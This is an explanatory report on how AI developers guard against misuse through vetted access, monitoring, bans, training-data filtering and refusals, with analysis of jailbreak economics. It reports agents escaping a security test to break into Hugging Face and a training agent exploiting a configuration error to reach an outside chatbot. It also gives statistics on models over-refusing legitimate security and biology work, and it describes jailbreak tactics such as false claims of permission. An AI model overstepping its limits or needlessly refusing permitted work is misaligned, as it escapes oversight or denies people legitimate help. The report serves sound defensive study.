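| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defenders, including some individual researchers | Early access to Astra | OpenAI's approval |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved penetration testers and similar teams | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with further approval | Single sign-on, multi-factor login and, for GPT-6 Cyber, approved networks by default |
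| OpenAI, Rosalind | Vetted life scientists | GPT-6 Rosalind | OpenAI's vetting |

Multi-factor login and approved networks make a stolen password much less useful, but they don't show whether a customer has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI deals with part of that problem by training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher names. In a test that Riley describes, the model worked on a hard task near easily compromised services that were off limits. It attacked one of them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in none once OpenAI added safety instructions. The training protects bystanders from stray attacks, but a customer can still lie about owning a target and name it as authorised.

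AI companies still monitor the customers they have vetted. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* lists misuse detection and blocks on high-risk activity among the model's safeguards. Google took a simpler approach in September 2026 and gave vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon first.

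### Life scientists and a question about sake

OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology. It offers GPT-6 Rosalind only to researchers it has vetted, at three times the price of the previous model. Demand for such schemes should grow if public models keep refusing harmless biology requests more often, as Astra did.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave describes asking Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system classified this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Gleave thinks developers can accept such wide safety margins in biology but not in hacking, because malicious code often looks much like ordinary system software and coding tools bring in much of the companies' revenue.

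Vetting lets a developer keep a wide safety margin around prohibited requests for the public and narrow it for people whose work comes close to them. But the developer must then decide which applicants to trust, and that is difficult. An employer can confirm that an applicant works on vaccines, but not what the applicant will ask the model next month.

### What early access has achieved

Project Glasswing's members found more than 129,000 software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, including 33,000 that Anthropic classed as high-risk. Yet when it launched a broader security effort in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Attackers can still exploit a known flaw until someone repairs it, and the software's owners may not have the staff to deal with so many.

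Restricting access gives owners time to make those repairs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage before attackers can get the same capabilities elsewhere. Similarly, a game publisher may need copy protection to last only twelve weeks, but in security the deadline depends on how fast owners repair their systems. Gleave puts other developers three to six months behind the leaders and notes that some hospitals take more than a year to install patches. If both figures are right, the window will close before those hospitals have installed them.

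### From a flag to a ban

Restricted access covers only a small share of customers. For everyone else, the developer has to notice misuse as it happens or afterwards. The developer would handle the account used to ask forty innocent-looking questions about making one illegal substance in roughly five steps.

First, a classifier flags some of the conversations. Like the first stage of Anthropic's newer classifiers, it can be oversensitive because it blocks nothing itself. OpenAI has built a similar system to watch its own models. According to Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the public service, AI agents and staff together look for users involved in hacking, biological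 misuse or distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers). They also look for cases where the model itself misbehaved.

Next, the investigators link conversations, including those from different accounts. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI hopes this will reveal repeated probing of the safeguards, accounts that act together, and misuse that becomes visible only over a series of requests.

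A person then decides what the pattern means, using whatever the company keeps. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. OpenAI is testing a signal-only system, Private Safety Processing, with business customers. The customer investigates each alert using its own records, which it may share with OpenAI to support an investigation or an appeal. This suits a bank that wants to catch an employee misusing the model, but it is weaker when the customer is the culprit, because OpenAI's staff would have to judge a signal without seeing the conversations behind it.

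If the reviewer confirms the misuse, the developer can suspend the account. OpenAI's usage policies also include other penalties. A milder response is to keep the account open but make the model refuse more requests, as OpenAI already does for accounts it considers higher risk.

Finally, the developer may report the user to the authorities. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* covers detecting, blocking and reporting such abuse and supporting police investigators, and stresses that this work requires many organisations to coordinate. Fighting other crimes also requires coordination, because a person banned by one company can take the project to a competitor.

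### How late developers notice

Some of the cases developers have disclosed involved a lot of activity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Security* news page that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Distillation, like spam, requires volume, so there is plenty to detect, and stopping a campaign halfway still prevents much of the damage.

Other harms are complete much sooner. Google detected and disrupted an attacker only after the attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

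OpenAI has published exact times for one case, which involved a research model rather than a customer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would have made little difference in September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

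Monitoring can also miss an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gleave points out that Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, and the September case suggests that this helped. Both cases took place on OpenAI's own computers, where it can see everything a model does, but it sees less of what a customer does with an answer.

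### Ten malicious users among a million

As with the chemistry question, most alarms are false when few people are guilty, even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It will flag about 10 malicious users and 1,000 innocent ones, so a flagged user has only about a 1% chance of being guilty. In general, if M of N users are malicious, d is the share of them that the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate, then

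share of flagged users who are guilty = Md / (Md + (N − M)f)

If a developer suspended everyone on the list, it would cut off a hundred innocent users for each malicious one. By the rule for web shops, that makes sense only if letting a malicious user continue does at least 99 times as much harm as suspending an innocent one. The harm might be that large if the user is seeking help with a biological weapon. For most other misuse, the developer needs to have someone review each flagged account before suspending it, which would take 168 hours for the whole list at ten minutes per account.

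Automated investigators can shorten the list. If they clear 99% of the innocent accounts and keep 90% of the malicious ones, about 10 innocent and 9 malicious accounts remain for human reviewers. This assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes.

Vetting changes the calculation because it changes which users are being monitored. The table compares the general public with 10,000 vetted users, with the same assumed detection rate for both.

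| Group | Malicious users | False-alarm rate | Innocent users flagged | Malicious users flagged | Share of flagged users who are guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General public, 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Vetted, one malicious user got in | 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.99 | 9% |
| Vetted, but no more honest than the public | 0.1 on average | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Vetted, with work that looks like an attack | 1 | 5% | 500 | 0.99 | 0.2% |

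Vetting makes the flags more reliable only if it keeps out a larger share of malicious applicants than of honest ones. Even when it doesn't, it cuts the number of flags from about 1,000 to 10, and a developer can investigate ten accounts properly. The developer also knows who these customers are, so it can call them and ask to see the contract for a penetration test.

The last row poses a problem for Daybreak and Anthropic's programme. Penetration testers' legitimate work involves the same activity the detector is supposed to catch, so a far larger share of it will look suspicious. A detector that works for the general public could be nearly useless for them. The developer needs other evidence of misuse, such as requests from an unfamiliar network or attacks on a system outside the agreed scope. This need helps to explain why OpenAI ties GPT-6 Cyber to approved networks.

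### Resold accounts and unverified claims

A ban has little effect on someone who can easily get another account. Anthropic doesn't let people or organisations based in China open Claude accounts, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one. Resellers supply these accounts and make banned ones cheap to replace.

Resale also weakens monitoring. If fifty people share an account, its history mixes their requests, so one person's suspicious pattern is harder to see. If the developer notices the pattern and bans the account, the other forty-nine lose access too. Legitimate intermediaries raise a similar problem. OpenRouter gives its customers access to many companies' models, and a developer may not know which customer sent a request. For this reason, Gleave considers a reputation system for accounts a missing part of the defence.

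Most customers also never have to prove what they say about themselves. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied AI chat logs that criminals had accidentally exposed and found that the criminals could usually get help with hacking by claiming, without proof, that they had permission. In one case, a model began to object only after it had produced the attack tool. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the criminals mostly used closed models, whose developers could at least have reviewed the accounts.

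These logs can't show how often safeguards succeed, because criminals whom a developer stopped early would have left shorter logs or none. The sample also includes only people careless enough to leave their records in public. But the finding supports the case for vetting, because a developer's staff can ask for documents before granting access.

### Who loses access

Blocks that inconvenience attackers can also stop defenders at a bad moment. Cisco Talos' *the story behind the intelligence* reports that Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data during the July break-in. Gleave says instead that closed models refused OpenAI's requests when it investigated, so it had to use an open-weight model. Whichever company it was needed help within hours, and applying for vetted access would probably have taken too long.

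Vetting also favours people who belong to an institution. Anthropic's Defense level is for public bodies, companies and universities, which puts independent researchers at a disadvantage, although OpenAI has begun to admit individuals to Daybreak Blue. A power company outside the United States might hesitate to apply for a level of access that involves checks by the American government. However, Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expanding its programme. Each expansion admits more honest defenders but adds some risk of admitting a dishonest one.

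Monitoring reduces privacy even for people who keep full access, since the developer has to keep some record of what they did. Banks and hospitals often can't allow a supplier to store their data. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CBINEWS that systems like OpenAI's could make AI easier for them to adopt. Gogia thinks the remaining difficulty is verification, because a customer that receives an alert has to work out what happened from its own records, and may never find out if those records are poor.

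### Identity checks or a deposit

Developers could make bans more effective by checking every customer's identity, as banks do. A ban would then apply to a person and not just to an email address and a payment card. Gleave prefers a minimum deposit. It would discourage banned users from opening new accounts by making each one cost money, and it wouldn't require anyone to hand over a passport.

Suppose a developer asks for a $100 deposit, which the customer can spend on later use. An honest customer eventually gets $100 worth of service, so the deposit costs them very little. Someone who is banned from ten accounts has to deposit $1,000 in total, and loses whatever was unspent at each ban. The deposit therefore works best when bans come quickly, because an attacker who uses up the $100 before anyone notices has paid only the normal price.

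A deposit would hardly deter a government's hackers or a criminal group that expects to earn $50,000 from one fraud. It would be a burden for a student in a poor country, and it doesn't suit free services unless they offer only weaker models. Resellers can also spread the deposit over their customers, so that $100 split among fifty buyers comes to $2 each.

Identity checks work better against resale, because for each account a reseller must find another person willing to take the risk. But criminals can pay people to lend their names, just as they already collect phones and established accounts to get past bot detection. The checks also create a store of identity documents that someone might steal, and they exclude people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

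Deposits and identity checks needn't apply to the same customers. A deposit could slow account turnover among the general public, who get a model with wide safety margins. Identity checks are easier to justify for the few customers who want those margins removed, and the access programmes for security and biology already use them in roughly this way.

### Open-weight models

All of these measures depend on the developer running the model. Once the weights are public, the developer has no accounts to ban, logs to review or customers to vet. Users can run the model without the classifiers and weaken its refusal training. The developer can't recall their copies, just as a game publisher can't recall cracked copies of a game.

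Refusal training alone may add little protection. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but under three kinds of attack it gave harmful help in 98–100% of cases in every domain. The attacks took 15 minutes to two and a half hours of work and required no special expertise. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were useful.

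FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could probably improve the results by adding classifiers there or banning accounts. It can't do either for people who have downloaded the model. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

Open-weight models also limit what a closed developer gains from its own safeguards. Cisco Talos saw one criminal give up on a model that refused and finish the job with an uncensored one. Gleave expects this to happen on a larger scale if American companies all adopt the best available protections, and notes that most open-weight models come from China. The problem is smaller when open-weight models trail far behind closed ones, because an attacker who has to switch gets a weaker assistant.

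### Removing dangerous material from training data

A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model never acquired. Developers can therefore try to remove dangerous documents from the training data, for example by using a classifier to find papers on making pathogens more infectious. Unlike the other defences, this one applies to every copy of the model, including those that people download and alter.

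Gleave counts this filtering among the most promising remedies for open-weight models, citing supporting work by independent researchers, the UK AI Security Institute and an Anthropic-sponsored project. OpenAI also used filtering for its open-weight model gpt-oss, which shows that a large company can build it into a model it releases. A filtered model is not permanently safe, because someone who has the missing documents could train the model on them. The protection therefore depends on how hard the material is to find and how much training it takes to restore the ability. A more capable model might also use general science to work out some of the missing material.

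Filtering works better for some subjects than others. Gleave thinks the line between safe and dangerous information is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where international treaties name the weapons and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which ordinary industry also needs. A filter that removed everything useful for making a nerve agent would probably remove a lot of industrial chemistry. The problem is worse in hacking, because a model trained without code that controls a computer's inner workings would be a poor programmer.

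Cost is another obstacle. Pre-training, in which a model learns from most of its data, is the most expensive stage of development, and Gleave says that nobody wants to interfere with it. To measure the effect of a filter, researchers have to train two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. FAR.AI can train a close copy of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model for about $100,000, and a version of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super for about $2 million, so a single comparison would cost roughly $200,000 with Nano or $4 million with Super. A non-profit could afford that, and it is small compared with what leading developers spend.

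Researchers are also developing ways to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove or lock that part later. If this works at full scale, a company could publish the weights without the part that contains knowledge about pathogens and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted biologists.

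## Does the CAPTCHA outcome carry over to model refusals?

CAPTCHA puzzles and refusals both stop some users from getting what they asked for, and skilled attackers have got past both. That alone doesn't mean developers will have to abandon refusals, since mail providers still rely on filters that spammers get past. The cases differ in several ways that affected how each contest turned out. In the table, "gap" means the difference a defence relies on, such as people being better than computers at reading distorted words.

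| | CAPTCHA puzzles | Copy protection | Spam filters | Image classifiers | Model refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the defender must tell apart | People and programs | Permitted and forbidden uses of a file the customer holds | Wanted and unwanted mail | What a picture shows, despite altered pixels | Harmful and legitimate requests |
| Does the gap shrink as AI improves? | Yes | No such gap, since the customer has the key | Unclear, both sides use AI | No, but defences improve slowly | Disputed, both sides use AI |
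| Does one break serve everyone? | Often, for one puzzle design | Yes, one copy is enough | No, each message must get through | Sometimes, since attacks can work on several models | Yes, if the jailbreak is universal and still works |
| How fast can the defender repair a break? | Quickly, while better puzzles remain | Never, for copies already in circulation | Often within hours | Slowly, by retraining | Quickly for separate classifiers, slowly for the model, never for open weights |
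| Cost of errors to legitimate users | Lost time, abandoned sign-ups | Restrictions on paying customers | Lost messages | Lower accuracy on ordinary images | Refused work, especially in biology and security |
| Harm per break | Usually small | Up to about a fifth of a game's revenue | Tiny for bulk spam, large for targeted fraud | Little so far, mostly in research | From trivial to catastrophic |
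| What replaced the defence | Risk scoring | Accounts, online checks, protection only at launch | Nothing, but providers added sender reputation and limits | Nothing, though much research moved to language models | Nothing yet, but developers added monitoring and vetted access |

No other column matches the one for refusals in every row. A universal jailbreak can serve many people, as a cracked game can, but a developer can fix the flaw while attackers are still using it, as a mail provider can. None of the older cases has a comparable range of harm. Mail providers could let some spam through to avoid blocking legitimate mail, but a model developer can't as readily let through requests for help with a biological weapon.

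### The argument from CAPTCHAs

The pessimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. CAPTCHAs failed because site owners relied on a gap between people and programs, and general progress in AI closed it.
2. Refusals rely on a gap of the same kind.
3. So general progress in AI will make refusals fail too.

Researchers were drawing similar comparisons by January 2025. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) described an arms race in which defenders mostly patched each attack after someone found it, and new jailbreaks took so few resources that even bloggers could maintain working ones.

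The premise about CAPTCHAs is largely right. A puzzle had to stay easy for people, whose abilities hardly changed, while programs kept improving. Designers could still put people ahead again for a while by changing the puzzle. In *COGNITION* (2025), GPT-5 passed a puzzle that involved picking the grid squares that showed a certain animal more than 95% of the time. When the researchers asked solvers to click on every visible eye instead, GPT-5 and three other model configurations never passed. But each such redesign uses up one more thing that people do better than programs, and newer models had beaten other puzzles within a year.

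General progress was only part of the cause. When Ousat and colleagues sent ready-made AI agents to log in to protected websites, success depended on more than the underlying model's reasoning ability. Two of the agents had their own CAPTCHA-solving systems. Comet, an AI browser, declined every trial under its safety policy, so its refusal prevented the login, as a CAPTCHA is meant to do.

CAPTCHAs also failed because attackers could pay people to solve them, a problem that better AI didn't create and harder puzzles couldn't fix. The paid solvers passed because a CAPTCHA checks whether the user is human, not whether they mean well. Refusals have a similar weakness when a criminal and a security professional ask for the same thing.

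### Who has to pass the test

The premise that refusals rely on the same kind of gap is much weaker, because a refusal doesn't require honest users to do anything that programs find hard. The safeguard has to recognise a harmful request and the attacker has to disguise one, and better AI can help with either task. CAPTCHA designers gained little from better models because people still had to solve the puzzle, but an AI developer can run its classifier on a better model, and honest users will notice only the classifier's delays and mistakes.

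*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models in which one model tried to jailbreak the other. More capable models were better attackers, but their success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than they were. If this trend continues, human attackers may become ineffective against future models. The limits of human ability, which kept designers from making CAPTCHAs ever harder, would then hold back the attackers.

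The same result means that a model that stays in service for years becomes easier to attack, because attackers can use ever stronger open-weight models against it. A model's own capability doesn't protect it by itself. In the competition that Davies described, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The two findings are compatible if a capable model makes a strong defence possible but the developer still has to build it.

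Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared what each side gets for its computing power. They trained models on attacks, then measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. Over the range they tested, the relationship was roughly

A ∝ Dˢ

where D is the computation the defender spends on this training and A is the computation the attacker needs. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A, and neither side gains. In every model they studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for instance, a defender who doubled its spending would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%.

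But the attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. If that continued, a large enough model would eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the study had about 14 billion parameters and most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The defender also has an advantage that the comparison leaves out, because it trains a model once, while the attacks in the study needed a separate search for each input.

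So progress in AI won't necessarily close the gap that refusals rely on, even though it closed the one that CAPTCHAs relied on. These studies don't show that it will widen the gap for refusals either.

### The case that the problem is getting harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a more serious argument for pessimism that doesn't depend on CAPTCHAs. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, they argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. An earlier version had the milder title *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

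Jailbreaks are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers because nobody has a formal test for a harmful answer. Image researchers limited attackers to small changes to each image, but a similar limit makes no sense for jailbreaks, because a bomb recipe is harmful whatever the user typed to get it.

The problem is harder to solve for text than for images. Text consists of separate words, and "harmful" isn't a number that a program can maximise, so it is difficult to search automatically for the worst case. Defenders can generate the strongest attacks automatically when they train on altered images, but with text they can't, so they mostly train on attacks they already know.

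Evaluation is harder partly because researchers often use one language model to judge whether another has given a harmful answer. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the judge also misses the harmful answers that the filter lets through. Companies also change their systems without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Later evidence supports the complaint about evaluation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused dangerous biology questions, then retested four of the models a few weeks later. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell by 15 percentage points, Grok 4.20's fell by 12, and only Claude Opus 4.8's held steady, so a ranking of these models made in May would have been wrong by July. Developers also disagree about which problems are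 serious. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer may treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency while another says that fixing the same sort of flaw isn't on its roadmap.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must still label real guacamole as guacamole. Rando and colleagues answer that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that a harmful request may break down into harmless-looking parts. Others say newer models are harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues reply that developers have made models more robust on average and barely more robust in the worst case.

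In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at 1.4%, fifty independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

However, the worst case is decisive only for a developer that promises to prevent every attack, not for one that aims to make attacks take a lot of effort. Rando and colleagues give good reasons to distrust a precise estimate of that effort, but measurement error can't easily explain the rise from minutes to hours of expert work in the best-defended subjects.

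### Gleave's change of mind

Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for ten years, and for most of that time he argued that attackers had the advantage. He also co-authored the study by Howe and colleagues, which found that attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. By the summer of 2026 he had changed his mind about one problem, stopping models from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many turns. He now thinks defence has the advantage there "with the right technologies".

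An image classifier makes one decision, so an attacker has to cause only one error. To help someone make a weapon, a model has to infer what the person wants and work toward it for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. Gleave adds that even a jailbroken model usually writes openly about the harmful aim in its reasoning, where a monitor can read it.

Long tasks therefore reverse the usual arithmetic of repeated attempts. Someone who wants a single bad answer needs one success in many tries, but someone who needs help with k steps has to get through all of them. If a monitor has a chance m of noticing each step, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

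(1 − m)ᵏ

With m at 5%, a 60-step project has about a 5% chance of finishing unnoticed. Setting several CAPTCHAs in a row relies on the same effect. For this to work, the monitor's mistakes must be fairly independent, because a jailbreak that fools it at the first step may fool it at every later one. The monitor must also flag honest work much less often than harmful work. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest steps would interrupt about 6% of honest 60-step projects, and wrongly flagging 5% would interrupt 95% of them.

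Gleave also gives a reason to expect quick repairs. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but a developer can cheaply retrain the separate classifiers around it. He compares a jailbreak to a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. An attacker can exploit it quietly for some time, but heavy use attracts attention and leads to a patch. He says FAR.AI needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-protected models, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed hours with inside help.

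One of FAR.AI's own results fits Gleave's view poorly. In its tests, models refused requests in which the user openly stated an intention to hurt people. Once a jailbreak worked, they answered these requests about as readily as technical questions whose purpose was hidden. A model may therefore recognise a harmful aim and still help. Gleave suggests that developers put little effort into such cases because an attacker can leave the intention out. He expects these cases to matter more in long projects, where a purpose is harder to hide. But that makes a separate monitor more important, since the jailbreak may not work on it.

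His optimism doesn't extend to dual-use requests. There, a monitor can read every word and still not know whether to object.

### Content that almost nobody else needs

A refusal system has to recognise content that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and it has to judge what a particular person intends to do with ordinary knowledge. Better AI can help a great deal with the first task, because everything the system needs is in the text.

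Biology has a fairly clear category of such content. Marshall and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 15 specialists write 542 questions in three groups:

- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 questions)** covers a tiny part of biology, such as detailed help with getting hold of dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these questions from the general public, and developers should keep the material out of training data.
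- **Biomedical dual-use research (149)** covers subjects such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should answer these questions only for verified researchers.
- **Related biology (144)** covers harmless questions, including some that come close to dangerous subjects. Models should always answer them.

The researchers put the questions to 52 models without any jailbreak, so the results show what models refuse by default, not how well they resist attack. On the first two groups together, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals clustered on questions close to the dangerous subjects rather than across biology in general.

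The trade-off can change. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 points, the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two points. This suggests that a developer can improve recognition within weeks with little effect on honest users.

Many models also failed on the same questions. Most of the 52 answered every question on one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. The same theme made up 42–45% of the wrong answers from the four most cautious models. An attacker can also choose the least cautious model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 95.2% of the questions that models should refuse, and adding five more models raised the total only to 97.5%. Even if one company's model is good at recognizing questions it should refuse, someone willing to use a different model may still get the information, although the answers may be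 worse.

Developers can justify wide safety margins here because the potential harm is so large. The rule for blocking a web shop's visitors also applies to requests, so a developer should refuse when the chance of malice exceeds C / (L + C). If wrongly refusing a question costs $10 (C) and answering an attacker causes $10 million of harm on average (L), the developer should refuse when the chance of malice is more than about one in a million, and so hardly needs to judge intent. If answering an attacker causes only $1,000 of harm, the threshold rises to about 1%, and refusing everyone to stop a few attackers does more harm than good.

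### Requests that look the same

Cybersecurity has far more requests of the second type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the ability to find software flaws quickly helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. A request to check a private codebase for common weaknesses could come from its owner or from a thief who stole it.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that models can give too much weight to how a user presents a request. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, with different introductions. All three refused one and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably work out intent from a request alone, and propose that developers judge what the request would accomplish. Their five criteria are how much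 of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often honest users make such requests.

For example, a system administrator may well need to know how to make a script start automatically on Windows. Doing the same on a certain type of network equipment is less common in honest work, takes more expertise and could do more harm. A developer might have its model answer the Windows question and refuse the other without guessing at anyone's motives. This makes decisions more consistent, but the model still refuses some honest network engineers and helps some criminals. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that judging requests one at a time misses a harmful project made up of small, ordinary ones.

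Honest users can't solve the problem by explaining themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that American students made while defending live computer systems in a competition. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% overall, including 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest.

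Students may have mentioned permission mostly when a request already looked suspicious. To check, the researchers removed the claims of permission from refused requests and tried again, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of the fall may be chance, since a model that refuses a request once might answer it on a second try. Newer models may also behave differently. But it isn't obvious that a model should trust a claim of permission. Criminals make such claims too, and the claims often worked in the chat logs that Cisco Talos studied.

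A claim to have permission is evidence that someone is honest only if honest people make it more often than attackers do. If 80% of both groups make it, it doesn't help distinguish them. If models began to give the claim weight, more attackers would make it.

This puts a limit on any system that sees only text. Suppose that a fraction v of malicious requests contain something that no honest user would write, and that the rest look just like honest ones. If the system wrongly refuses a share f of honest requests, the largest share d of malicious requests it can stop is

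d = v + (1 − v)f

With v at 10% and f at 1%, even a perfect reader would stop only 10.9% of the malicious requests. To stop half of them, it would have to refuse about 44% of the honest ones. A better model can get closer to this limit but can't exceed it, and attackers can lower v by writing more like honest users.

The comparison with CAPTCHAs holds for dual-use requests, though not because of progress in AI. A website couldn't tell a customer from a hired puzzle-solver by a correct answer, just as a model can't tell a penetration tester from an attacker when both send the same request. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the text about who the person is, their history and whether they have permission to test the system.

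Refusing more dual-use requests would also do more damage in cybersecurity than in biology. Gleave expects AI to help defenders rewrite vulnerable software and prove mathematically that important parts of it are correct, so refusing to help them leaves flaws open for longer. He sees no equivalent repair in biology. AI might speed up the development of a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

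## When to switch to monitoring or restricted access

Google stopped relying on distorted-text CAPTCHAs alone once its own program could read the hardest ones almost perfectly. AI developers are unlikely to get such a clear result about refusals, because every jailbreak test covers only some attacks. But they can look for the conditions that led other defenders to change course, and measure most of those conditions.

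Switching here means demoting refusals, not dropping them. Monitoring or restricted access becomes the main barrier and gets most of the new money.

### Seven signals

| Signal | How to measure it | Where it appeared before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to break stays flat while spending on defence rises | Run the same attack test on each version and compare the result with the safety budget | CAPTCHA puzzles, where hired solvers capped the attacker's cost |
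| New jailbreaks arrive faster than repairs | Days between discoveries, and days from discovery to repair | Denuvo's game protection in 2026 |
| False refusals rise with no gain in robustness | Share of harmless requests refused, at a fixed success rate for attacks | Distorted text that people misread and programs solved |
| Jailbreaks work on other models, or people sell them | Share of one model's jailbreaks that work on another, and black-market prices | The DVD code, CAPTCHA-solving services |
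| Attacks improve with general AI progress alone | Success of old and new attacking models against old and new defences | CAPTCHA puzzles and general agents |
| Harm per jailbreak outgrows what tests can rule out | Highest failure rate the tests allow × expected attacks × harm per success | Targeted email fraud |
| The text of a request can't reveal intent | Specialists sort requests without knowing who sent them | Hired CAPTCHA solvers |

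All of these measurements can mislead.

### Flat costs and slow repairs

The estimated cost of breaking a model's safeguards depends on the test as well as the model. Timm and colleagues put the median cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $393, but it rises to about $3,300 if the attacker skips the quick screening and tests every candidate thoroughly. A developer comparing versions therefore has to keep the method fixed. It should also count attempts as well as dollars, since halving the price of an attempt halves the cost of a jailbreak without weakening the safeguards.

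The test also has to be strong enough to find jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or in the later Fable 5, so their results can't show whether Anthropic's work between the two made jailbreaking harder.

For repairs, let λ be the number of new jailbreaks per day and T the average number of days each one works before the developer fixes it. If jailbreaks arrive at random and the repairs don't delay one another, the chance that attackers have at least one working jailbreak at a given moment is

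1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose new universal jailbreaks appear at random, one every 60 days on average, and each works for 10 days. Attackers then have a working jailbreak about 15% of the time. If one appears every 10 days on average and works for 30 days, they have one about 95% of the time, and fixing any single jailbreak makes little difference.

Outsiders can't measure either number well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. Companies also grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, so they could understate it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed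 xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open, because anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement and can warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would alert all affected developers and publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. Software security has had a body that coordinates reports and repairs this way since 1988.

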